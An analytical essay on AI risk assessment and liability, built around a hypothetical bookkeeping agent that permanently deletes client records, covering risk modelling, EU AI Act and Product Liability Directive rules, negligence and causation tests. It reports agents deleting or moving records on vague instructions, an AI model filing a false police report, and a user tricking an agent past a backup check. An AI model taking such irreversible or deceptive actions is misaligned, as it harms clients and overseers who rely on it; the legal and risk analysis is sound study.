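The deletion rate is the least certain input. With only 4 deletions observed, sampling error alone makes any rate from about 1 to 10 in 10,000 plausible. Counting the 16 doubtful runs, in which the agent moved records to a folder that empties automatically, would raise the rate to 20 in 10,000. Real requests may also differ from the test requests. It is therefore reasonable to check how the result changes if the true rate is ten times higher or lower.

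| Deletions per ambiguous task | Permanent losses a year | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 300 dollars |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 3,000 dollars |
| 1 in 200 | 0.3 | 26% | 30,000 dollars |

Suppose the deployer will accept an expected loss of up to 10,000 dollars a year. The middle estimate is well below that limit, and the high estimate is far above it. If the limit were 1,000 dollars, the service would be acceptable only on the low estimate.

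The service fails the 10,000-dollar limit if the deletion rate is above 1 in 600, so the deployer only has to find out whether the true rate is higher or lower than that. If only the 4 permanent deletions count, the service passes even at the top of the sampling range, about 1 in 1,000. If the 16 doubtful runs count too, the rate is 1 in 500 and the service fails. The deployer can settle this by finding out whether its users would notice the missing records within 30 days, but not by running more tests of the same kind.

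The middle estimate can mislead even if nobody has made a mistake. If the deployer considers the three rows equally likely, the average expected loss is 11,100 dollars, which is over the limit. The high value raises the average far more than the low value reduces it, so an analyst who reports only the middle estimate makes the risk look smaller than it is. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times to show the spread of results.

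*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that one could use the upper end of a range out of caution, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. That choice depends on which error would be worse, so whoever evaluates the risk should make it. The analyst should give them the whole range, the point at which the answer changes, and the assumptions about backups and use that must hold for the estimate to remain valid.

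### Models of larger risks

The research organisation SaferAI has applied this approach to criminals and states that use AI for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers divided each attack into steps from a standard catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, and assumed that an attacker must complete every step in the model.

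The researchers first estimated the annual damage in a world where AI gives attackers negligible help. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine security experts made these estimates. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their numbers. Because a single scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert, the researchers also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios.

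With the best AI available in autumn 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which left out the highest losses and so lowered the average.

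In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They are right, because with that tenfold gap a developer could pass or fail a limit in dollars depending on whom it asked. The comparisons within the models are more useful. None of the four factors dominated across scenarios, which suggests that developers will miss part of the increase in risk if they look only at whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed. The models also need updating, because the AI they treat as "state of the art"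 is now more than a year old.

Wisakanto and colleagues have analysts estimate likelihood and severity less precisely, in bands such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. If each band spanned a factor of ten, the estimate of 0.03 losses a year would fall in the band from 0.01 to 0.1. Bands avoid a false impression of accuracy, but a tenfold error would still move the estimate into the next band.

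### What the EU Code requires and what companies do

Commitment 3 of the European Commission's Code requires a signatory to model and estimate each systemic risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and to base the modelling on its risk scenarios. The signatory's tests of the AI model must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. After release, the signatory must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the AI model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

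The Code is much less strict about the form of the estimate. A signatory may provide a probability distribution, a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The Code also doesn't define "state of the art", and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what it is for AI risk modelling. Two signatories could comply with analyses of very different quality. The one with the vaguer analysis would have trouble choosing a safety margin, because nobody can tell how far "unlikely" is from a limit.

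Outside the Code, many assessments have involved no calculation of this kind. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations had published by November 2022. Thirteen set out a procedure, and all thirteen relied on questionnaires or checklists that the development team or other people involved filled in. Some calculated a score automatically, but from the same subjective answers. A deployer could truthfully answer "yes" to a question about backups without discovering that they fail 30% of the time. Only two of the 16 frameworks considered risks that remain after a safeguard or that the safeguard itself creates.

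In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that the most advanced developers mainly used capability tests, written safety arguments known as safety cases, and scattered quantitative studies. These methods provide more evidence than a questionnaire, but the tests measure what a model can do rather than how much harm will follow. Developers also often write scenarios and estimate probabilities in separate projects, so they may quantify whatever they have data on instead of what matters most in the scenario. The findings don't show whether ordinary deployers still rely on checklists, because Jackson and colleagues did not repeat the 2023 survey.

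### Whether these methods suit AI

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed unsuitable tools from hardware engineering, such as fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and what would follow. Both tools work well for parts that break at random and at rates engineers have measured. Software fails because of its design, and keeps failing under the same conditions until someone changes that design. Counting these failures as if they were random doesn't reveal their cause. AI models are even harder to analyse, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

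A fair criticism of the 1 in 2,000 figure is that the model probably doesn't delete records at random. Some phrasings may trigger a deletion almost every time, and others never. The rate would then depend on the mix of requests, and it could jump if the deployer signed up bookkeepers who phrase things differently. Reading the transcripts of the 4 deletions to find a common trigger might be more useful than running another 10,000 tests.

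The fault tree's logic is more reliable than its numbers, because a working backup blocks both routes to a permanent loss whatever the deletion rate is. But a tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. To find others, Khlaaf recommends methods that examine the whole system, such as system-theoretic process analysis. In this method, the analyst treats the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. For the bookkeeping agent, one such command is a permanent deletion before anyone has checked that a backup exists, which can happen even when no component malfunctions.

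Khlaaf's own scheme still multiplies a hazard's probability by its severity, and it doesn't specify how to determine the probability. The dispute is therefore much more about how to find hazards and where the numbers come from than about multiplying them. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that component failure rates don't work for AI. They also warn that an AI system may discover ways of failing that its designers never anticipated, a problem that choosing different bands can't solve.

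Developers of general-purpose models face a different difficulty, because they can't list all the uses. Khlaaf considers the risk of such a model intractable to evaluate without a defined use, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not "generic" vehicles. Zanotti and colleagues also find that the risks of general-purpose systems are often hard to analyse in advance.

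The developer and its deployers can partly solve this problem by dividing the work. The developer measures how often the model deletes records under various kinds of instruction and access, and each deployer combines those rates with its own figures. This won't work for deliberate misuse, because the developer can't get such figures from criminals. SaferAI dealt with this by selecting representative combinations of attacker, target and method. But it favoured attacks that have been common in the past, so its nine scenarios could easily miss a new kind of attack that AI makes possible.

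Rare catastrophes have no base rate, and testing can't establish one. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate with test flights alone. Murray and colleagues convert this limit to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years.

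Analysts usually break the catastrophe into steps, measure the ones they can and ask experts about the rest. Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of five steps could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243. Such an estimate can't show that a risk is below a strict limit, but analysts can still use it to find the step where a safeguard would help most. It also lets experts see which number they disagree about, which they can't do if one calls the risk "unlikely" and another calls it "plausible".

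Harms to people's rights are hard to express as a single number. The AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative method for doing this. The analyst starts with a broad scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, narrows it to specific uses, such as facial recognition, and asks which legal duties and rights each use affects. Where rights conflict, the analyst weighs them by asking whether the interference is proportionate, and may revise the conclusion as circumstances change.

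The deleted records could include payroll files that a former employee needs to prove a claim for unpaid wages. The 100,000 dollars covers the client's loss but not the employee's lost chance of a fair hearing, which has no sensible price. The analyst can still estimate how often such evidence would be lost. *R-BED* allows severity to be measured in units such as the number of people affected, and does not claim that non-monetary harms can be priced. If each permanent loss destroyed the evidence of ten employees, the analyst could report 0.3 employees affected a year next to the 3,000 dollars, without adding the two together. Whoever evaluates the risk would then have to decide whether cheaper bookkeeping justifies the risk.

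## How an assessment made before a harm affects responsibility after it

A court may later consider an estimate such as 0.03 permanent losses of records a year. The estimate could help the client by showing that the deployer knew records might be lost, or help the deployer by showing that it took the risk seriously. Its effect depends largely on whether the law required an assessment and what the deployer did with the result.

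### Who has to assess what

The AI Act puts the main duty on the developer of a high-risk system. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, so it can't change them after seeing the results. The duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If clients might lack backups, for example, the developer could warn deployers or make the agent check for a copy before deleting data.

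The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

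A deployer depends on the developer for much of this information. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending act adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament, strengthens the developer's duty to share it. When another firm turns a developer's system into a high-risk one, the developer must tell that firm about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to make that change.

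None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 27 covers only the first group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards, only one of which, on quality management, had appeared by then.

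Developers of the most advanced models already have to assess systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. Most of them have signed the Commission's Code of Practice, and Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four tasks internally: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One way to comply is to assign oversight to a board committee and risk management to the head of research or product. Under that arrangement, the executive who supports the work, which includes conducting risk assessments, must have no responsibility for research or product development. This protects the risk estimate from the influence of people who want to launch the model. Dividing the work also leaves a record of who knew what, and the signatory must keep its main documentation for at least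 ten years after the model reaches the market.

The deleted-records case falls outside all three regimes. Ordinary bookkeeping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the deployer provides no public service, and the loss is far too small to be systemic. If the developer and the deployer assess the risk anyway, they will do so because of contracts, their customers or general liability law.

### Foreseeability

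In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. A party is not usually liable for harm that nobody in its position could reasonably have foreseen. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) gives the example of *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case. A railway employee helped a man onto a departing train, the man dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion brought down scales that injured a woman on the platform. The court held that the employee owed her no duty because he could not reasonably have foreseen that chain of events.

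A deletion is much easier to foresee. A developer whose own report lists 4 permanent deletions in 10,000 ambiguous requests can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. But the client may not need that report, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Zhong and colleagues found 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, so a developer that had never tested for the problem would have to explain why.

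The report is more important as evidence of what the developer knew. In the United States, a jury can add punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, that these depend on whether the company knew of the danger and "shipped anyway". Most states require more than knowledge, such as conscious disregard for other people's safety. A developer that knew about the deletions would therefore be in a much better position if it had warned every deployer to keep backups than if it had kept quiet.

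The foreseeable harm generally has to be of the same kind as the actual one, but the sequence of events can differ. An entry about deleted records would cover the client's loss even if nobody had pictured a bookkeeper tidying up. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that emailed the records to a competitor. A vague entry such as "the model may behave unexpectedly" is bad for the developer because a claimant can quote it after almost any accident, and it doesn't help a deployer prevent one.

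A party can foresee a harm and still not be at fault. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Players had hit balls that far about six times in some 30 years, so the club knew it could happen. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no negligence because the risk was so small. A court therefore needs some idea of how likely the harm was, which a risk analysis can provide.

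### The Learned Hand test

The best-known formula for weighing a risk against the burden of preventing it comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), such as keeping someone on board. An owner who omits those precautions fails to take proper care if B is less than P × L. Courts elsewhere often weigh similar factors without a formula. Swedish courts, for example, consider the risk of damage, its likely extent, the alternatives, and whether the party could have realised all this.

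Suppose the deployer could make the agent ask for confirmation before every permanent deletion, at a cost of 2,000 dollars a year in programming and users' time. The expected loss is 3,000 dollars a year. If asking for confirmation would prevent every loss, leaving it out is a lack of care, because it costs less than the expected loss.

No confirmation step prevents every loss. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of confirmation prompts, and bookkeepers may approve them as readily. The deployer should therefore compare the cost of the step with the loss it would actually prevent. If it stopped half the losses, it would save 1,500 dollars a year, and the deployer could reasonably do without it.

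| Deletions per ambiguous task | Expected loss a year | Share of losses the step must prevent to be worth 2,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 300 dollars | More than 100%, so it is never worth the cost |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3,000 dollars | 67% |
| 1 in 200 | 30,000 dollars | 7% |

Even if a confirmation step worked perfectly, whether the deployer was careless would depend on whether the deletion rate was above or below 1 in 3,000. The developer's tests found a rate of 1 in 2,500, but because of sampling error alone, the true rate could be 1 in 10,000. A court could therefore accept the tests as sound and still have trouble deciding whether the deployer was careless.

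The deployer can't rely on this uncertainty as a defence. If the three rows are equally likely, the expected loss averages 11,100 dollars, and the step is worth its cost even if it prevents only 18% of losses.

The result also depends on what other precautions are in place. Suppose spending 500 dollars a year on better backups would reduce the backup failure rate from 30% to 3%. This would prevent 2,700 dollars of expected loss and leave only 300 dollars for the confirmation step to prevent, so the deployer could omit the step without being careless. After a loss, the client's lawyer will emphasise whichever precaution would have prevented it. The deployer will find it easier to defend its choice if it compared the options beforehand and kept a record of the comparison.

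If a developer has a thousand such deployers, each with an expected loss of 3,000 dollars a year, their combined expected loss is 3 million dollars a year. Suppose retraining the model to remove the flaw would cost 1 million dollars a year. No single deployer would pay that much to avoid a loss of 3,000 dollars. But the retraining would cost less than the combined loss, so by Hand's formula the developer could be careless for leaving in a flaw that each deployer could reasonably tolerate.

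The formula leaves out any harm that nobody has put a value on, such as the former employee's lost evidence, so a deployer that relies on it alone will take too little care.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability can make a developer pay even if it took every precaution required under Hand's formula. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

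The deleted-records case probably falls outside the new Directive. Only natural persons can claim for their damage, and they can claim for lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. If the client is a business, it would have to rely on its contracts or national negligence law. To see how the Directive works, suppose instead that someone uses the agent to sort a friend's personal papers, and it deletes the only copy.

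Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use, other products likely to be used with this one, and any ability to keep learning after release. The list doesn't include the cost of precautions, but a court could still consider it. If the developer's assessment notes that people often give vague instructions, the developer will find it hard to argue that the friend's use of the agent was unforeseeable. Telling users about the risk of deletion may lower the safety they can expect, but they probably still don't have to accept an agent that destroys the only copy of a document when it could have archived the document instead.

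An assessment can also affect who counts as the manufacturer. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Article 4(18) first looks to product safety rules to determine which modifications are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

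- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk

Suppose a firm buys a finished agent that can only read files, gives it permission to delete them, and sells the result. This change clearly increases the risk. If the maker's initial assessment covered only reading, and no safety rule sets a threshold, the firm probably becomes a manufacturer. If the maker foresaw agents with permission to delete in that assessment, the firm does not become a manufacturer by making this change. The deployer in the deleted-records case is already the manufacturer of the bookkeeping agent, without modifying anything, because it develops the agent itself.

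This seems to give a maker a limited incentive to keep its assessment narrow. Every use it fails to foresee could make somebody else liable, but the original maker remains liable for defects that were there from the start, and Article 7 refers to reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the maker foresaw it. It is also unclear what happens if the maker foresees a change and forbids it. Read literally, Article 4(18) would treat the change as foreseen, so the firm that ignored the prohibition might avoid becoming a manufacturer. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a clear prohibition releases the original developer from helping the firm that makes the change, so a developer's lawyer would have to consider both rules before drafting a prohibition.

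### Disclosure, presumptions and defences

Someone who has lost their personal papers will rarely know how often the model deletes things. Article 9 of the Directive (not of the AI Act) helps them find out. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. A developer could therefore have to hand over its test results, the transcripts of the 4 deletions and the record of who approved the release.

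If it refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's risk management duty applies, a developer of a high-risk system that skipped the required work could face a presumption of defect for breaching a safety requirement. The bookkeeping agent's developer could not, because it has no such duty.

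If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. If the defect or causation is excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the court presumes whichever the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a detailed assessment may be its best evidence. A developer with transcripts of 10,000 test runs can at least show what usually triggers a deletion, and perhaps that the friend's instruction did not.

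The defence in Article 11 most relevant to risk assessment excuses a maker if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer whose tests produced 4 deletions cannot use it, and neither can a developer that ran no tests if others could have found the flaw. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same defence in the 1985 directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the particular maker knew. The defence might still work for a failure that no existing test could reveal, but countries can keep existing laws that exclude it or pass new ones that exclude it for specific kinds of product.

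If the manufacturer still controls the product after release, for instance because it can update it, the defence also depends on what was discoverable during that period. Manufacturers can also argue that the defect arose after release, but not if the defect is in software they control or results from a missing safety update. A developer that hosts its own model should therefore keep its assessment up to date, because a flaw that was undiscoverable at release may be described in a published paper months later.

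A developer may judge a residual risk acceptable under the AI Act and still have to compensate people harmed as a result. Under Article 11 of the EU Product Liability Directive, complying with the AI Act is a defence only if the Act's requirements caused the defect, which would be unusual.

### Whether liability punishes candour

VandeHei and Allen argue that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". The companies that warn most honestly produce the most evidence that they foresaw the harm, so the two expect company lawyers to press for blander documents. They give no example of a lawyer who has done this, but lawyers do have that incentive.

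A lawsuit filed in California in November 2026 shows how claimants can use companies' disclosures. Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) reports that they want to freeze the companies' models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a series of incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had disclosed that incident a month earlier. The groups seek an injunction rather than damages, so the case may not show much about how courts will treat such disclosures after a loss. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that executives' warnings about existential risk have also led lawyers to ask whether anyone can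 sue before a disaster.

Older evidence suggests that jurors can react badly to a careful analysis. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors accounts of companies whose products had killed people. The jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A deployer that writes "2,000 dollars is more than the 1,500 dollars we would save" may be following Hand's reasoning exactly and still give the client's lawyer strong evidence to use against it.

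Records can also protect a company. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to argue that they spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may regard even unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies to document their risk controls. If jurors assume in hindsight that a developer should have known of a risk, its best protection may be a dated document showing what it knew and how it responded.

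A simple calculation shows when a frank assessment costs a developer money. Suppose the developer with a thousand deployers faces 3 million dollars in losses a year. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that injured people recover 60% of their losses from it if it has written nothing down, and 90% if its files contain a frank assessment.

| What the developer does | Losses a year | What it pays |
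|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing down | 3 million dollars | 1.8 million dollars |
| Writes the risk down but changes nothing | 3 million dollars | 2.7 million dollars |
| Writes the risk down and prevents half the losses | 1.5 million dollars | 1.35 million dollars |

Excluding the cost of the fix, the frank developer pays less than the silent one if its assessment helps it prevent more than a third of the losses. It pays more if it writes down the risk and then ignores it, and punitive damages could make the difference much larger. It is hard to call this unfair when a fix is available. The worry is more serious when nobody knows how to fix the hazard, because the developer's only choices may then be to withhold the model or release it with a document that a future claimant will quote. Such hazards include some of the largest risks, for which governments most need honest estimates.

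A mandatory assessment has to be written, but it can still be vague. The European Commission's Code allows a probability to be given as "unlikely", and most of the standards that would show what counts as an adequate assessment under the AI Act do not exist yet.

The Directive's presumptions deter a company from hiding an assessment. They are less effective against a company that never made one, because it has nothing to disclose. Such a company is still vulnerable if the malfunction was obvious or the assessment was mandatory. The Directive also imposes strict liability, so a claimant doesn't have to prove fault and gains less from a document showing that the developer knew of the danger, although the document may still help to prove the defect. Writing down a known danger should therefore hurt a developer less under the Directive than under American negligence law with punitive damages.

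A safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets certain conditions, would address the worry more directly. The Directive contains no safe harbour for careful assessment. The Code comes closest, in a recital stating that a serious incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. US federal courts don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. That rule wouldn't cover an assessment written before the accident. US law also keeps certain hospital safety reports out of most court cases, which encourages reporting but can deprive an injured patient of evidence.

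A narrower rule would let the client use the assessment to claim compensation but not punitive damages, if the developer had shared it with its deployers before the loss. The client could still recover the full $100,000, and the deployer would have learned about the four deletions in time to check its backups.

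## When several inputs and actions cause one harm

To recover any of the 100,000 dollars, the client usually has to prove that somebody's conduct caused the loss. The standard legal test for causation works well when one act leads to one harm. But under that test, only the developer counts as a cause in the deleted-records case, and both the deployer and the user escape responsibility, which can't be right.

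### The but-for test

A condition is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls the but-for test by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law.

The model's flaw passes the test, but the user's and the deployer's ambiguities both fail it, because with the flaw present either one was enough to cause the deletion. Under this test, the user and the deployer each avoid responsibility only because the other was also vague.

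Judges face the same problem when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. Neither fire was necessary to destroy the house. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts still hold both fire-setters liable if both were at fault, and almost always hold a single fire-setter liable if the other fire was natural.

Some lawyers try to save the but-for test by describing the harm more precisely. A judge would then ask whether these records would have disappeared at that moment, through that command. The user's wording may well have affected the command, so it would count as a cause, but so would the user's typing speed, because it affected the moment. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US case law, once recommended asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test gives the right result for the fires,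 but mostly because it is vague.

### The NESS test

The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is a better repair. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré originated the idea, and Wright (1985) developed it in *Causation in Tort Law*. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. This holds even if other sufficient sets also existed.

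The flaw, the user's ambiguity and the lack of a second copy were together enough to destroy the records. The flaw and the lack of a second copy would not have been enough without the ambiguity, so the user's ambiguity is a cause under the NESS test. The deployer's ambiguity is also a cause, because the same reasoning holds when it replaces the user's in the set. The flaw belongs to both sets. These sets are the same as the minimal cut sets in the fault tree, except that a fault tree covers everything that might happen, while the NESS test covers only conditions that actually occurred.

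Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that its weak point is the word "sufficient". Suppose the deployer's standing instructions start a clean-up at 2 a.m., and the agent deletes the records. The user's vague request arrives at 9 a.m., when there is nothing left to delete, so the user didn't cause the loss. A defender of the test would say that the user's set of conditions lacks a necessary one, namely that the records still existed at 9 a.m.

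Halpern discusses a similar case, in which someone shoots a woman who has just drunk poisoned tea, and replies that the extra condition adds nothing. Given the flaw and the user's request, the records will be gone by 9:01 whether or not they existed at 9. Without a definition of sufficiency, the test might therefore count the user as a cause. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, distinguishes causal sufficiency from merely analytical or empirical sufficiency. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) goes further by writing the causal laws as equations, so anyone can check which sets are sufficient.

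### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also begin with equations. Whoever wants to know what caused a harm must first write down a model, which lists the relevant variables and how they depend on one another. For the deleted-records case, one equation is enough:

loss = flaw AND (user's ambiguity OR deployer's ambiguity)

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions of the definition. In each of them, a condition or group of conditions is a cause if it passes three checks:

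1. The conditions and the harm both actually occurred.
2. In a permitted comparison situation, changing the conditions would have prevented the harm.
3. No smaller part of the group passes the first two checks.

The versions differ in which comparison situations they permit. The 2001 and 2005 versions let one change other facts, within limits. If the deployer had written precise instructions, the survival of the records would have depended only on the user's request, so these versions count the user's ambiguity as a cause. By the same reasoning, the deployer's ambiguity is also a cause.

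In the 2015 version, one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not change them. The records would have been saved only if both ambiguities had changed, so the pair is a cause and each ambiguity is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that parts of causes are often what people ordinarily call causes, so the practical difference is small.

| Condition | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern–Pearl, 2015 |
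|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's flaw | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| User's ambiguity | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Deployer's ambiguity | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

The definition also handles the 2 a.m. clean-up, provided the model includes a variable for whether each run deleted anything. If we hold fixed the fact that the 9 a.m. run deleted nothing, precise instructions from the deployer would have saved the records, but a precise request from the user would not, because the 2 a.m. run would still have deleted them. So the deployer's ambiguity is a cause and the user's is not. A log of times and commands could therefore decide the question. In the original case the log may not help, because the language model processes the standing instructions and the request together, and the log may not show which of them mattered.

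The result depends on the choice of variables, because anything left in the background can't be a cause. The developer's lawyer might treat the flaw as background, like the oxygen in a forest fire, since everybody knows that language models make mistakes. The client's lawyer would make it a variable. Halpern considers this dependence on variables an advantage, because the parties can argue about how best to represent the facts instead of about the word "cause". That makes the disagreement clearer, but a judge still has to settle it. Theorists haven't settled on a definition either. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them and itself compares twelve alternatives.

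None of these tests measures how much each cause contributed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every vote is a cause of the victory under the Halpern–Pearl definition, just as each winning vote is in a 6–5 result. The client can use the tests to show that the developer, the deployer and the user all contributed to the loss, but assigning each of them a numerical share requires a separate formula or a judgement about fault.

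### Intervening acts and misuse

Every harm has many causes, including the electricity that powered the agent. Courts therefore also require a "proximate" cause, one closely enough connected to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear definition of the term, only phrases that courts wrongly treat as synonyms, such as "direct", "not remote" and "foreseeable". In one of its examples, a railway was at fault for delaying a train, which was then hit by a flood much further down the line. The delay was a but-for cause of the damage, though only by coincidence.

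As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, the third Restatement limits liability to harms within the scope of the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Supplying a model that deletes files on vague instructions is careless because people may lose their records, so that loss is within the scope. Flood damage to a delayed train is outside it, because the risk of floods is not what makes the delay wrongful.

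A later human act can also relieve an earlier party of liability. Under the traditional rule, the later person must act voluntarily and independently, and must be highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm. Recklessness is sometimes enough, but carelessness is not. The bookkeeper's vague request therefore doesn't relieve the developer or the deployer. Neither does the agent's choice to delete the records, because the agent is not a responsible person. Mukherjee and Chang treat such a choice as the developer's risk coming true.

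Now suppose the deployer makes the agent refuse to delete records unless another copy exists. To hide an accounting mistake from the client, the user falsely tells the agent that there is a copy, and the agent deletes the records. Under the traditional rule, the user's intention would probably relieve the deployer and the developer of liability. If the user had merely been impatient and assumed that a copy existed, the deployer and the developer could still be liable.

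Under the third Restatement, even a deliberate act doesn't relieve the earlier party of liability if the act falls within the scope of the risk that party created. Much then depends on how foreseeable the misuse was. If one false sentence defeats the check, the deployer should have expected somebody to write it and could have made the agent look for the copy. But if the user spent weeks developing a new technique, it would be hard to call the deployer careless. Mukherjee and Chang similarly argue that when a user tricks an AI system into ignoring its restrictions, the malicious prompt may supersede the developer's negligence, but the developer may still be liable if the system is easy to exploit.

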